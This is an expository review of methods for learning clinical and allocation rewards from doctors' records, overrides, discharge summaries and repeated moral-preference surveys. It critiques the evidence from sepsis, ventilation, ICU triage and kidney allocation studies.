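Early systems for recommending treatment in intensive care used hand-written rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes one that gave 15 points if a patient survived to leave hospital and deducted 15 if the patient died. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer part of the reward from doctors' behaviour instead.

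One study used records of 707 hospital admissions to examine when doctors took patients off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol they gave. The reward had seven hand-written parts, including one for stable vital signs and a penalty for each extra hour on the ventilator, and only their weights were unknown. The method assumes that the probability of a doctor choosing an action is proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's long-term value under a given set of weights and α describes how consistently doctors pick the best action. This resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but with eight options instead of two.

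A policy trained on the inferred weights, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, matched the doctors' actions 53.9% of the time. A policy that gave all seven parts equal weight matched them 53.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs in a normal range and shortening the time on the ventilator. But the doctors' actions are weak evidence for either set of weights if both predict them almost equally well. Ng and Russell identified this problem in 2000. The policy also matched sedative doses better for patients who had to go back on the ventilator (63.4%) than for those whose ventilation went well (44.5%), even though the researchers took a return to the ventilator as a sign of wrong decisions.

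In *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Ren and Dong (2020) later combined a long-term reward with direct imitation of doctors. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) returned to written rewards, including a penalty for deaths, and used a much larger dataset of 47,144 stays. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) keeps the inverse approach but allows a doctor's aims to change as a patient gets better or worse. It divides each case into shorter stretches and uses a Bradley–Terry model to contrast expert treatment with treatment that failed.

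Researchers sometimes have to infer clinicians' actions as well as their preferences. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) studies children on a machine that takes over the work of the heart or lungs, using records that don't show when clinicians intervened. If the oxygen level in a child's arteries rises from 50 to 100 mmHg, the researchers infer that a clinician did something to raise it. If the child improved without any intervention, the data would include a decision that nobody made.

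### Overrides as comparisons

A treatment record shows only what the clinician did. When a clinician overrides a system's recommendation, by rejecting or changing it, the override also shows an option the clinician turned down. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose using overrides as preference labels. They work at a company called Altitude and developed the idea while running a system that makes recommendations to clinicians who treat chronic illness.

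Each response a clinician gives to a recommendation becomes a comparison. If she accepts the recommendation, it ranks above whatever would have happened without it. If she rejects it and does something else, her alternative ranks above the recommendation. If she modifies it, for instance by halving the dose, her version ranks above the original, and the small change also suggests that the original was nearly right but needed adjusting in that direction.

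In the main example, the system recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for a 67-year-old with heart failure. The drug lowers the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26%. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training has never started anyone on the drug, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts, as she does with 95% of recommendations. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, but only the experienced doctor judged whether it suited the patient.

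Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides by their cause:

| Cause | Example | What the system should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has told the doctor that he isn't taking his medication | The information it holds about patients |
| Judgement | The doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The reward |
| Workflow | There is no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing |
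| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The rules it knows about |
| Capability | The clinician has never started the drug | Its estimate of the clinician's skill |

Clinicians don't usually say why they didn't follow a recommendation, so a classifier has to infer the likely reason from what they did instead, how they responded to past recommendations and what skilled colleagues do in similar cases. The system can also offer reasons that clinicians can select with one click, such as "not comfortable initiating".

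### Separating skill from preference

To keep inexperience from looking like disagreement, the method gives each clinician a capability score κ between 0 and 1 for each field of medicine. The probability that she prefers her alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

P(a′ ≻ r) = σ(β(κ) · [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

where R is the reward, which also depends on the patient's condition and on how the clinic gets paid. The same β(κ) multiplies each clinician's contribution to the loss, so answers from skilled clinicians count for more. Fitting alternates between two steps. The algorithm first holds the reward fixed and estimates each clinician's capability from how well the reward predicts her choices. It then holds the capabilities fixed and refits the reward.

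The aim is to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops recommending a good but difficult treatment because many clinicians lack the skill to use it. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians have a capability of about 0.2 and override the recommendation. Suppose the other 15 have the maximum capability of 1 and accept it. If β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0.5, the overrides have a total weight of 38.5 and the acceptances 22.5, so the weighted feedback still counts against the treatment. If β₁ is 4, the totals are 63 and 75, and the feedback favors it. Singh and colleagues don't say how large β₁ should be.

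The alternating steps are also partly circular, because a clinician counts as skilled if she agrees with the current reward. If the inexperienced majority shaped that reward, its members will look more skilled than the experts. To address this, Singh and colleagues start from credentials and years of experience, and later check the reward against patients' outcomes. If the actions it favours go with worse outcomes, they discard it and start again. This check needs careful causal analysis, since clinicians may have referred the sickest patients. They also warn that if skilled clinicians share a bad habit, giving their answers extra weight will make the reward worse.

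Payment raises a similar problem. A clinic that earns money from every visit has a reason to refer the heart patient, so a referral there may not mean the doctor thinks it is best for the patient. The model takes the payment contract as an input, but the contract may never vary within a single organisation, in which case its effect can't be estimated from the data.

The paper proposes a detailed method for separating skill from preference, but it reports no test of the method on data and says that validation is under way. Its estimate that one clinician would produce 10,000 to 15,000 responses in six months is illustrative.

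### Scoring discharge summaries

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, use what doctors write about a patient's stay. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat it partly with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The team had a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read discharge summaries from a Boston hospital and score each patient's course from 1 to 5:

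- 1: the patient died suddenly, and treatment might have prevented it.
- 2: the patient died after a long or inevitable decline.
- 3: the patient survived but did badly, for example by needing permanent dialysis or moving to hospice care.
- 4: the patient partly recovered.
- 5: the patient recovered well.

The language model also gave each summary a relevance rating from 0 to 1, based on how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. The training program then paired patients with different scores and treated the course with the higher score as preferred. Each pair's weight was the gap between the scores multiplied by both relevance ratings. Scores of 5 and 2 with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a weight of 2.16, while scores of 5 and 4 with ratings of 0.5 each give 0.25.

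A Bradley–Terry model with an added margin for larger gaps learned from these pairs to assign a reward to each four-hour period, based on 48 facts about the patient and the doses given. The final dataset had 25,370 stays. The learned reward was then used to train a treatment policy, which had no budget and so never had to choose between patients.

It is unclear whose preferences this reward contains. The doctors who wrote the summaries never compared two patients. The ranking comes from the researchers' prompt, which includes the rule that every death is worse than every survival. A patient who wanted hospice care is therefore likely to get a 3 even if her doctors respected her wishes. This makes the method closer to the written instructions discussed in an earlier section, with the summaries supplying the facts.

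Three of the paper's authors, all clinicians, scored 150 of the summaries. The language model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time, so the model can evidently apply the scale about as well as they can. This comparison doesn't test whether the summaries were accurate or whether the scale was a good one.

### Did the sepsis policy help patients?

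Tan and colleagues assessed the policy without using it to treat patients. They measured how far each patient's actual doses were from the doses the policy recommended, then tested whether patients whose doses were closer to the recommendations did better, adjusting for age, initial severity and several other factors. They chose this method over off-policy evaluation because they had trained each policy on a different reward.

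For every standard deviation further that treatment was from the policy, patients had 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week, and their shock lasted 7.8 hours longer. The corresponding figures for a policy trained only to prevent deaths were 0.62 days and 5.1 hours. The two policies did about equally well on deaths. The pattern was similar among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, although the differences in recovery were smaller.

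The control results make these figures hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues also tested a policy that picks doses at random, and they describe its associations with outcomes as weak or inconsistent. But in their supplementary results, shock ended 4.2 hours sooner for every standard deviation further from the random policy. That difference is more than half the size of the main result.

One likely reason is that distance from a policy partly reflects how much treatment a patient received. On the study's five-step dose scales, a patient who gets neither fluids nor vasopressors is on average 3.2 steps from a random recommendation, compared with 1.9 steps for a patient on the middle dose of both. Patients who need no vasopressors also tend to be those whose shock is over. The learned policy may benefit from a similar effect. It recommends little treatment for milder cases, so a patient who unexpectedly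 gets worse and needs more will end up far from the policy and do badly, whether or not the policy's advice was good. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't show cause and effect.

### When no bed is free

Suppose a doctor declines to admit a patient to intensive care because the unit is full. Her decision is recorded the same way as if he had been too well to need a bed. A model trained on the record as if she had chosen freely will learn that patients like him should have low priority.

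The number of free beds can have a large effect on admission decisions. In *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage*, Orsini, Blaak and colleagues (2014) followed 95 patients at a hospital in Brooklyn. Doctors admitted 91% of patients when two beds were free, 69% when one was free and 33% when none was. Average severity was almost the same in all three groups. In a Bradley–Terry model, the value of admitting a patient relative to refusing falls from 2.27 with two beds free to −0.69 with none, although the doctors may have judged the patient's case equally strong each time. Orsini and colleagues conclude that decisions didn't depend on the number of free beds, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They didn't collect the reasons for refusals.

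*Does space make waste?* (Mery and Kahn, 2013) discusses a larger Canadian study of 3,494 hospital patients whose condition suddenly worsened. According to a summary in The Hospitalist, doctors admitted 21.4% of them to intensive care when more than two beds were free and 11.6% when none was. The goals of care also changed more often when the unit was full (14.9% of patients compared with 8.5%), usually towards less aggressive treatment. Someone reading the records later could easily mistake such a change for the patient's own wish. A move to comfort care also strongly favours a score of 3 on the sepsis scale, so a shortage of beds could appear in the reward as a poor treatment outcome.

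The misreading can lead to unfair treatment when shortages affect some groups more than others. For example, two hospitals may have equally ill patients, but one is in a poor district and usually full. If the data include each patient's address but not the number of free beds, the model will attribute the lower admission rate to the address. A policy trained on the resulting reward would rank patients from the poor district lower even when beds are free.

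Some effects of scarcity leave no record. In interviews for *Referral and admission to intensive care*, doctors at a Tanzanian hospital said they often didn't consider intensive care because the unit was always full. Patients who weren't referred for this reason never appear as refusals. An audit in South Africa, *Causes and Outcomes of Intensive Care Admission Refusals*, attributes almost a fifth of refusals to a lack of staffed beds, but notes that the real reasons were not always easy to determine from the records.

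Singh and colleagues would probably class a refusal for lack of beds as a workflow override and give it no weight. That makes sense for heart failure drugs, but for an allocation model it would discard the decisions most worth learning from. The classifier could also miss the cause, because comparing a doctor with her colleagues won't reveal a shortage that affects them all. In the ventilator study, the first algorithm Yu and colleagues tried never settled on a stable policy. They attributed this partly to a shortage of intensive care beds, which they said distorted how long patients stayed. They switched algorithms but didn't add bed supply to the data. The sepsis model's 48 facts don't include it either.

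A better record would list the free beds and everyone who needed one at the time. Doctors can still face a choice when the unit is full. Eight of the Brooklyn patients got a bed when none was free, presumably because staff moved somebody else out. In such cases the doctor was comparing the new patient with those already in the unit, and researchers could use that decision as a case-level comparison if the record identified those patients.

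The same mistake can happen with patients' choices. In *Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye (2024) inferred from attendance records at an Australian clinic that patients slightly prefer video appointments to visits in person. But the clinic chose the type of appointment, and patients could only attend or miss it. The fitted model also predicts that patients miss video appointments slightly more often. The strongest preference for video was inferred from only eight private patients.

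### When nobody reads the alert

Hospital software often warns doctors about possible drug interactions and other dangers so frequently that they stop paying attention. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Suppose a tired doctor reads one alert in five and follows half of those she reads. She follows 10% overall, so the Bradley–Terry model gives following an alert a score of −2.2 relative to ignoring it, although the score would be zero if the model used only the alerts she read.

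Singh and colleagues argue that chronic care is a better source of data than one-off medication alerts, because the same clinician responds to similar recommendations repeatedly and the system can track the patients' outcomes. The repetition helps to identify clinicians who habitually accept or reject everything. But none of their five causes quite fits an alert that nobody read. Even "workflow" covers only clinicians who agreed with the recommendation and couldn't act on it. If a clinician is an expert, her capability score may also give extra weight to her dismissals of alerts she didn't read.

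A system that learns from these dismissals may stop showing the alert and then get no more responses that could correct the mistake. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally showing some suppressed recommendations again to test them. Recording whether the doctor opened the alert would also help, since leaving an alert unopened doesn't show what she thinks of its advice.

### When the writer knows the ending

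A doctor who writes a discharge summary already knows whether the patient survived. If two patients with sepsis get the same sensible treatment and only one survives, the sepsis method ranks the survivor's course higher. If survival differed only by luck, such errors would mostly average out over thousands of patients. But sicker patients get more vasopressors and die more often, so unless the data fully capture how ill they were, the reward will penalize the drugs for some of the harm caused by the illness.

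The wording of the summary can also affect the score. One doctor might describe a death as a sudden collapse, and another might call the same death the inevitable end of an overwhelming infection. The language model would give the first account a 1 and the second a 2, so the treatment would look better in the second case. Doctors write summaries mainly to hand over or document a patient's care, and a doctor who worries about blame has a reason to call a death unavoidable.

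Tan and colleagues include the patient's initial severity in the prompt and acknowledge that the reward may inherit biases from the notes. Their relevance rating reduces the influence of vague summaries, but hindsight can make an account clearer, and the prompt reserves the highest ratings for summaries in which the course of treatment explains the outcome. They suggest using notes from throughout the stay in future work. Notes from the first two days would record what doctors thought before they knew the outcome. Researchers could check whether a reward learned from those notes favours the same treatments as one learned from the summaries.

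## Whether one person's answers are stable

A survey avoids some of the problems with hospital records, but a respondent may answer the same question differently a week later. A reward fitted to her first answers would then reflect only what she thought that day, and a policy trained on it might refuse an organ to a patient she would have chosen on another day.

Response stability is the share of times a person gives her most frequent answer when the same question is repeated. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, or an instability of 20%. These figures overstate how consistent people are. A person who is 85% stable contradicts herself in about a quarter of pairs of answers (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255). Someone who flips a coin each time has an average stability of about 62% over ten answers, rather than 50%, because one side usually comes up more often by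 luck.

An answer can change for several reasons:

- Mistake: she misread the question or clicked on the wrong patient.
- Indifference: she thinks the two patients have equally strong claims and is happy to pick either.
- Incomparability: she can't rank the patients, perhaps because one has young children and the other has waited for years, but she doesn't consider them equal either.
- Change of mind: she has reconsidered how much waiting time should count.
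- Change of circumstances: her values are the same, but something else is different, such as who has already received help.

Response stability can't distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who changes her mind once. A person who picks A in her first six answers and B in the last four is 60% stable, about the same as someone who flips a coin for each answer.

To measure model stability, researchers fit a separate model to all of one person's answers from each session, then check how often the models choose the same patient in new pairs. This can reveal a change in the person's priorities even if she never sees the same pair twice.

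### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked lay people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The team recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first and 52 in the second.

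In the second study, three of the repeated pairs were uncontroversial, with about 99% of answers favouring the same patient. People departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on these pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs. In the first study, only one pair divided people as much as the team had intended, and people departed from their usual answer on it 10% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a wider range for controversial pairs, 10% to 18%.

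Careless clicking can't explain much of this, because it should affect easy pairs as often as hard ones. The team had also removed sessions in which people failed an attention check. In the second study, people had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. People also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, so they weren't rushing the hard pairs. On one pair, for example, one participant averaged 13.7 seconds when she departed from her usual answer and 9.1 seconds when she gave it.

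Instability depended more on how close the two patients were in the person's own view. Boerstler and colleagues fitted feature weights to each person's answers and used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts (rank correlation 0.54).

In the second study, the team also compared logistic models fitted to different sessions with the same person. Two such models agreed on 82.7% of all possible pairs. Some of the disagreement arose because 60 answers aren't enough to determine anyone's rule exactly. When the team simulated people who followed a fixed rule without errors, the session models still agreed only 89.3% of the time. So less than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions came from inconsistency in that person's answers.

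Models of different people agreed 77.7% of the time, only five percentage points less than models of the same person. The true difference is probably larger, because the team fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes them more precise than models fitted to a single session.

### Four hundred people

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar survey with far more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were about two days apart. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children and past violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, ranging from the easiest, where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, to the hardest, where the features were split four to four.

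Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. Someone answering at random would have an instability of 34% to 38% over six to ten repeats, so the highest average was more than half the level expected from random answers.

People's answers were less stable on pairs that were difficult for them and when they considered more features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that instability isn't just random noise. The link with difficulty doesn't establish this, because random noise changes answers most often when two scores are close. Their measure of difficulty also depends partly on the noise, because erratic answers produce small fitted weights, which bring the two scores in every pair closer together. Boerstler and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size.

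To measure model stability, the team corrected for agreement by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that agree on 85% of pairs, when chance alone would give 50%, score 0.70. The team then divided participants at the median on both kinds of stability:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
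| Stable | Stable | 147 | Used few features from the start and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then relied on fewer |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with weights that moved from session to session |

A person's estimated weights can change between sessions even if their values don't, because weights estimated from 60 erratic answers would vary anyway. The paper measures this change as a running total, which can only grow, so its rise over the sessions isn't evidence of drift. Overall model stability is also a sum over consecutive sessions. Unless the team adjusted it for missing sessions, people who completed three would look less stable than people who completed five.

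When Bradley–Terry networks were trained on one person at a time to predict that person's answers, their error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. Even a perfect model would not remove all of this gap. If a person has a firm preference but accidentally reverses 15% of her answers, a model that has learned her preference perfectly will still get 15% of her test answers wrong. The gap may therefore overstate how badly the networks learned the values of people whose answers were unstable. GPT-2, trained on everyone's answers together, had a gap of only five points but made more errors in every group.

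### Nurses and doctors in training

These participants were lay people with no stake in the decisions. Clinicians might give steadier answers, and some evidence comes from triage studies in which staff assess the same written cases twice.

*Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* reports on 59 senior medical students and 43 senior house officers who assigned urgency levels to 25 cases. When they saw a case again, they gave it the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 97% of the time. This is closer to the kidney results than it looks, because the 74% measures how often two answers match, and a person with a response stability of 85% would give matching answers about 75% of the time. However, a triage scale has more than two options, so two answers are less likely to match by chance.

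*Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)* found more stable answers among ten nurses in Saudi Arabia, whose repeated ratings had a kappa of 0.871. Kappa corrects for chance as the formula above does, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With only five senior and five junior nurses, the study is weak evidence about nurses in general.

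At the other extreme, *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones* discusses test-retest kappas of 0.33 for nurses and 0.18 for nursing students, and suggests that poorly written cases may be the cause. If a case leaves out vital signs or other symptoms, a nurse has to make assumptions about them and may make different ones the next time. The same could happen with a two-patient question that leaves out relevant facts.

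Triage is also easier to judge consistently than many allocation questions, because nurses match symptoms to a written scale and can be trained to give the expected answer. A doctor has no such scale for deciding whether a parent of two should get a liver before someone who has waited three years longer. Someone who is consistent in triage may not be consistent in that choice, or in deciding whom to admit to intensive care.

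### What random reversals do to the weights

Suppose a respondent would pick the sicker of two patients 90% of the time, but 15% of her answers come out reversed at random. The data will then show her picking the sicker patient with probability

0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The log-odds are 2.20 for a probability of 0.90 and 1.27 for 0.78, so the fitted reward underestimates her preference by more than 40%. Collecting more answers doesn't correct this, because the estimate converges to 1.27.

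If the error rate is the same for every question, a comparison of two patients still ranks them correctly, but the error rate may depend on the kind of question. Suppose the respondent cares equally about urgency and survival after the transplant. When patients differ in only one of these, she prefers the better candidate 90% of the time. She reverses only 2% of her answers about urgency, which is easy to understand, but 25% of her answers about survival, because the percentages confuse her. The observed probabilities of her choosing the better candidate are then 0.88 for urgency and 0.70 for survival, which give log-odds of 2.03 and 0.85. The reward therefore gives urgency 2.4 times as much weight as survival, and the policy will favour sicker patients more than she wants.

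Differences in how often people answer by mistake cause a similar problem. Suppose one respondent picks the sicker patient 90% of the time and another picks the patient who has waited longer 90% of the time. Their pooled answers should be evenly split. But if the first reverses 5% of her answers and the second reverses 25%, the sicker patient gets 58% of the pooled answers. People who are tired or answering in a second language could lose influence this way without anybody intending it.

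Researchers who know the error rate e can correct the observed probability p′ with p = (p′ − e) / (1 − 2e). In the first example, (0.78 − 0.15) / 0.70 recovers the original 0.90. Christiano and colleagues made this kind of correction when they allowed for random answers, which was equivalent to an e of 5%.

The error rate e is hard to estimate because asking the same question repeatedly yields only the 0.78, which could come from a strong preference with many errors or a milder one with none. The kidney studies also suggest that a single error rate for all pairs would be wrong, since people in Boerstler and colleagues' second study changed about 1% of their answers on easy pairs and more than 12% on hard ones. If the hard pairs are close calls, the reversals reflect how weak people's preferences are, and correcting for them as errors would make those preferences look stronger than they are.

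### Noise to remove or learning to follow

Suppose that in the first three of five sessions a respondent gives a kidney to patient A, who has children, and in the last two to patient B, who has waited longer. If we treat the change as noise, we weight the sessions equally, and A's share is 60%. If we think she has learned something about her own values, recent answers should count for more. When each session counts half as much as the next, A's share falls to 23%, and a policy trained on her answers would favour B.

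Giving recent answers more weight makes the estimate less precise. In this example, five sessions provide only about as much information as 2.8 equally weighted sessions. If the change was noise, this loss of precision brings no benefit.

Keswani and colleagues argue that training should follow "legitimate" changes in moral views and ignore those caused by fatigue or lapses of attention. The two are hard to tell apart in their data. People with stable answers relied on fewer features as the study went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence, or working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better evidence. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were two days apart, so tiredness from one should have worn off by the next, but boredom with the whole study might have lasted.

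People who used many features throughout are just as hard to interpret. If their preferences are still forming, researchers should ask more questions and wait. If they have settled on weighing every case in detail, a system could use their current answers and point out contradictions among them.

Repeating questions within a session would help separate noise from drift. If answers vary at random, two answers to the same question should disagree as often within a session as between sessions. If people are changing their minds, answers from different sessions should disagree more. Keswani and colleagues repeated pairs both within and between sessions, but their stability score combines the two. They found only modest signs of drift. Models fitted to individual sessions agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a rank correlation of −0.12). In three of four tests, prediction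 errors for the least stable group clearly increased with the number of questions since training.

In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a measure of response stability to a model trained on everyone's kidney choices. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, rising with some algorithms and falling with others. This isn't surprising, since how consistently someone answers doesn't indicate which patient she prefers.

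Asking people for their reasons is more promising. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Four changed their opinion while explaining it. One first said a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then decided they were a sign of quality of life. A survey would have recorded only an inconsistency, but the explanation makes it look like a considered change. Another six were unsure of their judgements, and some participants said more information about the patients could change their decisions.

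Researchers could also show a respondent her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. If she chooses one and can explain why, they have a reason to give it more weight. If she still can't decide, they shouldn't treat her latest answer as her settled view.

### When the situation has changed

A person can also give different answers because her values depend on what has already happened. Chen, Williams and colleagues, in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, studied this with 33 online workers and an imaginary epidemic in which a cure was scarce. Each of 20 questions compared two plans for distributing the cure over three phases. Six overlapping groups could get priority, including elderly people, caregivers and essential workers. The model scored a situation as

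w₁ · min(x₁, c₁) + … + w₆ · min(x₆, c₆)

where xᵢ is the share of group i that has received the cure, wᵢ is the group's weight and cᵢ is the share beyond which further cures for that group add nothing.

Suppose the share of caregivers who have the cure has a weight of 3 until it reaches 40%, and the share of elderly people who have it has a weight of 2 until it reaches 80%. Raising the caregivers' share is worth more until it reaches 40%, and after that elderly people come first. Someone who chooses caregivers in January and elderly people in March may be following the same rule both times, if the caregivers' share reached 40% in between.

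On average, caregivers had the highest priority at the start. Elderly people and those who had followed public-health advice moved up as more people received the cure. The sample was too small to establish statistical significance, and part of the result follows from the model's design, in which a group can only lose priority as more of its members are cured. However, participants' written reasons generally fitted the inferred priorities.

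If a survey doesn't say who has already received help, respondents may assume something different each time they answer, and researchers will mistake the changed answers for unstable preferences. A policy's own decisions also change who still needs help, so a reward learned from questions about the start of an epidemic may no longer fit people's views a few months later.

### Do people add up weights?

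Even a perfectly stable person may not reason the way a weighted sum assumes. In the interviews, ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other rules in which a feature's effect isn't proportional to its size. Their methods included:

- Yes-or-no features: some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many.
- Cut-offs: some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.
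- Ignoring small differences: one participant set aside a two-year difference in waiting time.
- Interactions: two said that children should count only if the children or the patient were young.
- Fixed order: one looked first at years of life gained and turned to dependents only if the years were close.

Others gave each patient points for favourable features, which is closer to a weighted sum. When interviewers showed participants five descriptions of how people decide, many said that adding up weights matched their approach best, but they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much. People who had a strategy weren't always comfortable with the result. One participant explained her choice in a hard case and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

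A weighted sum can misrepresent such people in predictable ways. If a respondent thinks one child counts as much as three, the fitted model will still give some weight to each extra child. It will then rank a parent of three above an otherwise identical parent of one, a ranking she explicitly rejects. Researchers can fix this by adding a feature for whether someone has any children. But different people need different features, and each new feature requires more questions.

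People's descriptions of their own reasoning aren't fully reliable either. Some interviewees mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. In the larger survey, people with stable answers seemed to use fewer features in their choices than they reported using.

Weighted sums also predict fairly well, and language models did no better in the heart transplant study. But a model can be accurate on average and still make systematic errors. A weighted sum and a threshold rule will often pick the same patient when one patient is better on most features, but different patients when one has a very large advantage on one feature and the other is better on something the person considers more important.

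### Priorities that come first

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, developed a model for people who put their considerations in a fixed order. A lexicographic order works like a dictionary, which compares second letters only if the first letters are the same. The model has several rewards in order of priority, and the probability that A is clearly better than B on reward i is

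1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ[rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ]))

Here αᵢ describes how consistently the person judges, and εᵢ is the smallest difference that matters. If neither patient is clearly better on the first reward, the comparison moves to the second, and so on.

Suppose a doctor puts urgency first but ignores differences of less than 60 days in how long patients would survive without a transplant. When the difference is smaller than that, she picks the patient who would gain more years of life.

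| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 180 days | 12 |
| B | 140 days | 10 |
| C | 100 days | 8 |

A respondent might prefer patient A to B and B to C, because in each pair the first patient gains more years and the difference in urgency is small, but prefer C to A, because C would die 80 days sooner than A. If she gives these three answers every time, her response stability is 100%, but no method that assigns each patient a single score can reproduce them.

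Hüyük and colleagues applied the model to records of US liver allocation in 2019, covering 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. They compared patients by need (how soon a patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many extra days she would gain from one). An ordinary single reward treated one day of need as worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however much the patients differed. The lexicographic model put need first, so once two patients' need differed by more than about 65 days, practically no difference in benefit could outweigh it.

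This result may reflect the allocation rules more than anyone's values. The US system offered livers according to how sick patients were, and doctors then decided whether to accept. A model fitted to the resulting matches would probably give need the most weight even if the doctors disagreed with that priority.

The team also tested the method on simulated cancer treatment, where it predicted 92.4% of choices, compared with 89.1% for a single reward. The researchers had generated those choices with a lexicographic rule, so the test shows that the method can find such priorities but not whether doctors have them.

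### When neither patient comes first

Most surveys make people choose even when they can't rank the two patients. If a respondent then picks at random, her answers are evenly split and the Bradley–Terry model gives both patients the same score. Equal scores are reasonable if she is indifferent, but they can be wrong if she finds the patients incomparable.

A small change to one patient can help tell these apart. Suppose a respondent can't choose between A, who has a young child, and B, who has waited six years longer. We then tell her that A would gain an extra six months of life from the transplant. If she had considered the patients equal, she should now choose A. If she still can't choose, she probably finds the two claims incomparable.

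*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge label two options as incomparable when neither is better overall. The model then infers several rewards instead of one, which keeps competing goals separate. The extra label makes fitting harder. The usual Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference between scores, so training with a weighted sum can't get stuck in a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that meets their requirements has this property when there are several goals. Some error can therefore remain even with many comparisons.

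A transplant service still has to give the organ to someone. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients care about the result even when the person choosing between them doesn't. If respondents can say that two patients are incomparable, the service at least knows which choices it shouldn't make using the learned reward alone, and it can refer them to a committee or hold a lottery. Before relying on those answers, researchers would need to repeat these questions too, to check that people find the same pairs incomparable each time.

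## Whose preferences count when people disagree

Two respondents can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other, and a hospital can follow only one policy. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether patient A or patient B should get the last intensive-care bed. Their disagreement can come from three sources:

- Facts: one doctor thinks A has a 60% chance of surviving with the bed, and the other thinks 20%.
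- Values: they agree about the chances, but one would favour the younger patient and the other thinks age shouldn't matter.
- Roles: one is A's own doctor and feels obliged to argue for him, while the other runs the unit and wants to keep a bed for tonight's emergencies.

Better evidence can settle a disagreement about facts but not one about values. When people disagree because of their roles, the hospital has to decide whose job it is to choose. Fitting a reward to everyone's pooled answers means counting those answers as votes, whether the disagreement comes from facts, values or roles.

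### How much clinicians agree

Nurses who sort emergency patients with a written urgency scale agree fairly well with each other. Studies usually report kappa, the chance-corrected measure from the previous section, or Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for larger groups of raters. *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* reports an alpha of 0.78 for 69 Swiss nurses rating 30 written cases. In *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage*, two groups of nurses rated 254 real patients, with a kappa of 0.69 on a Chinese scale and 0.73 on an Australasian one. *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* reports an adapted kappa of 0.94 at one hospital.

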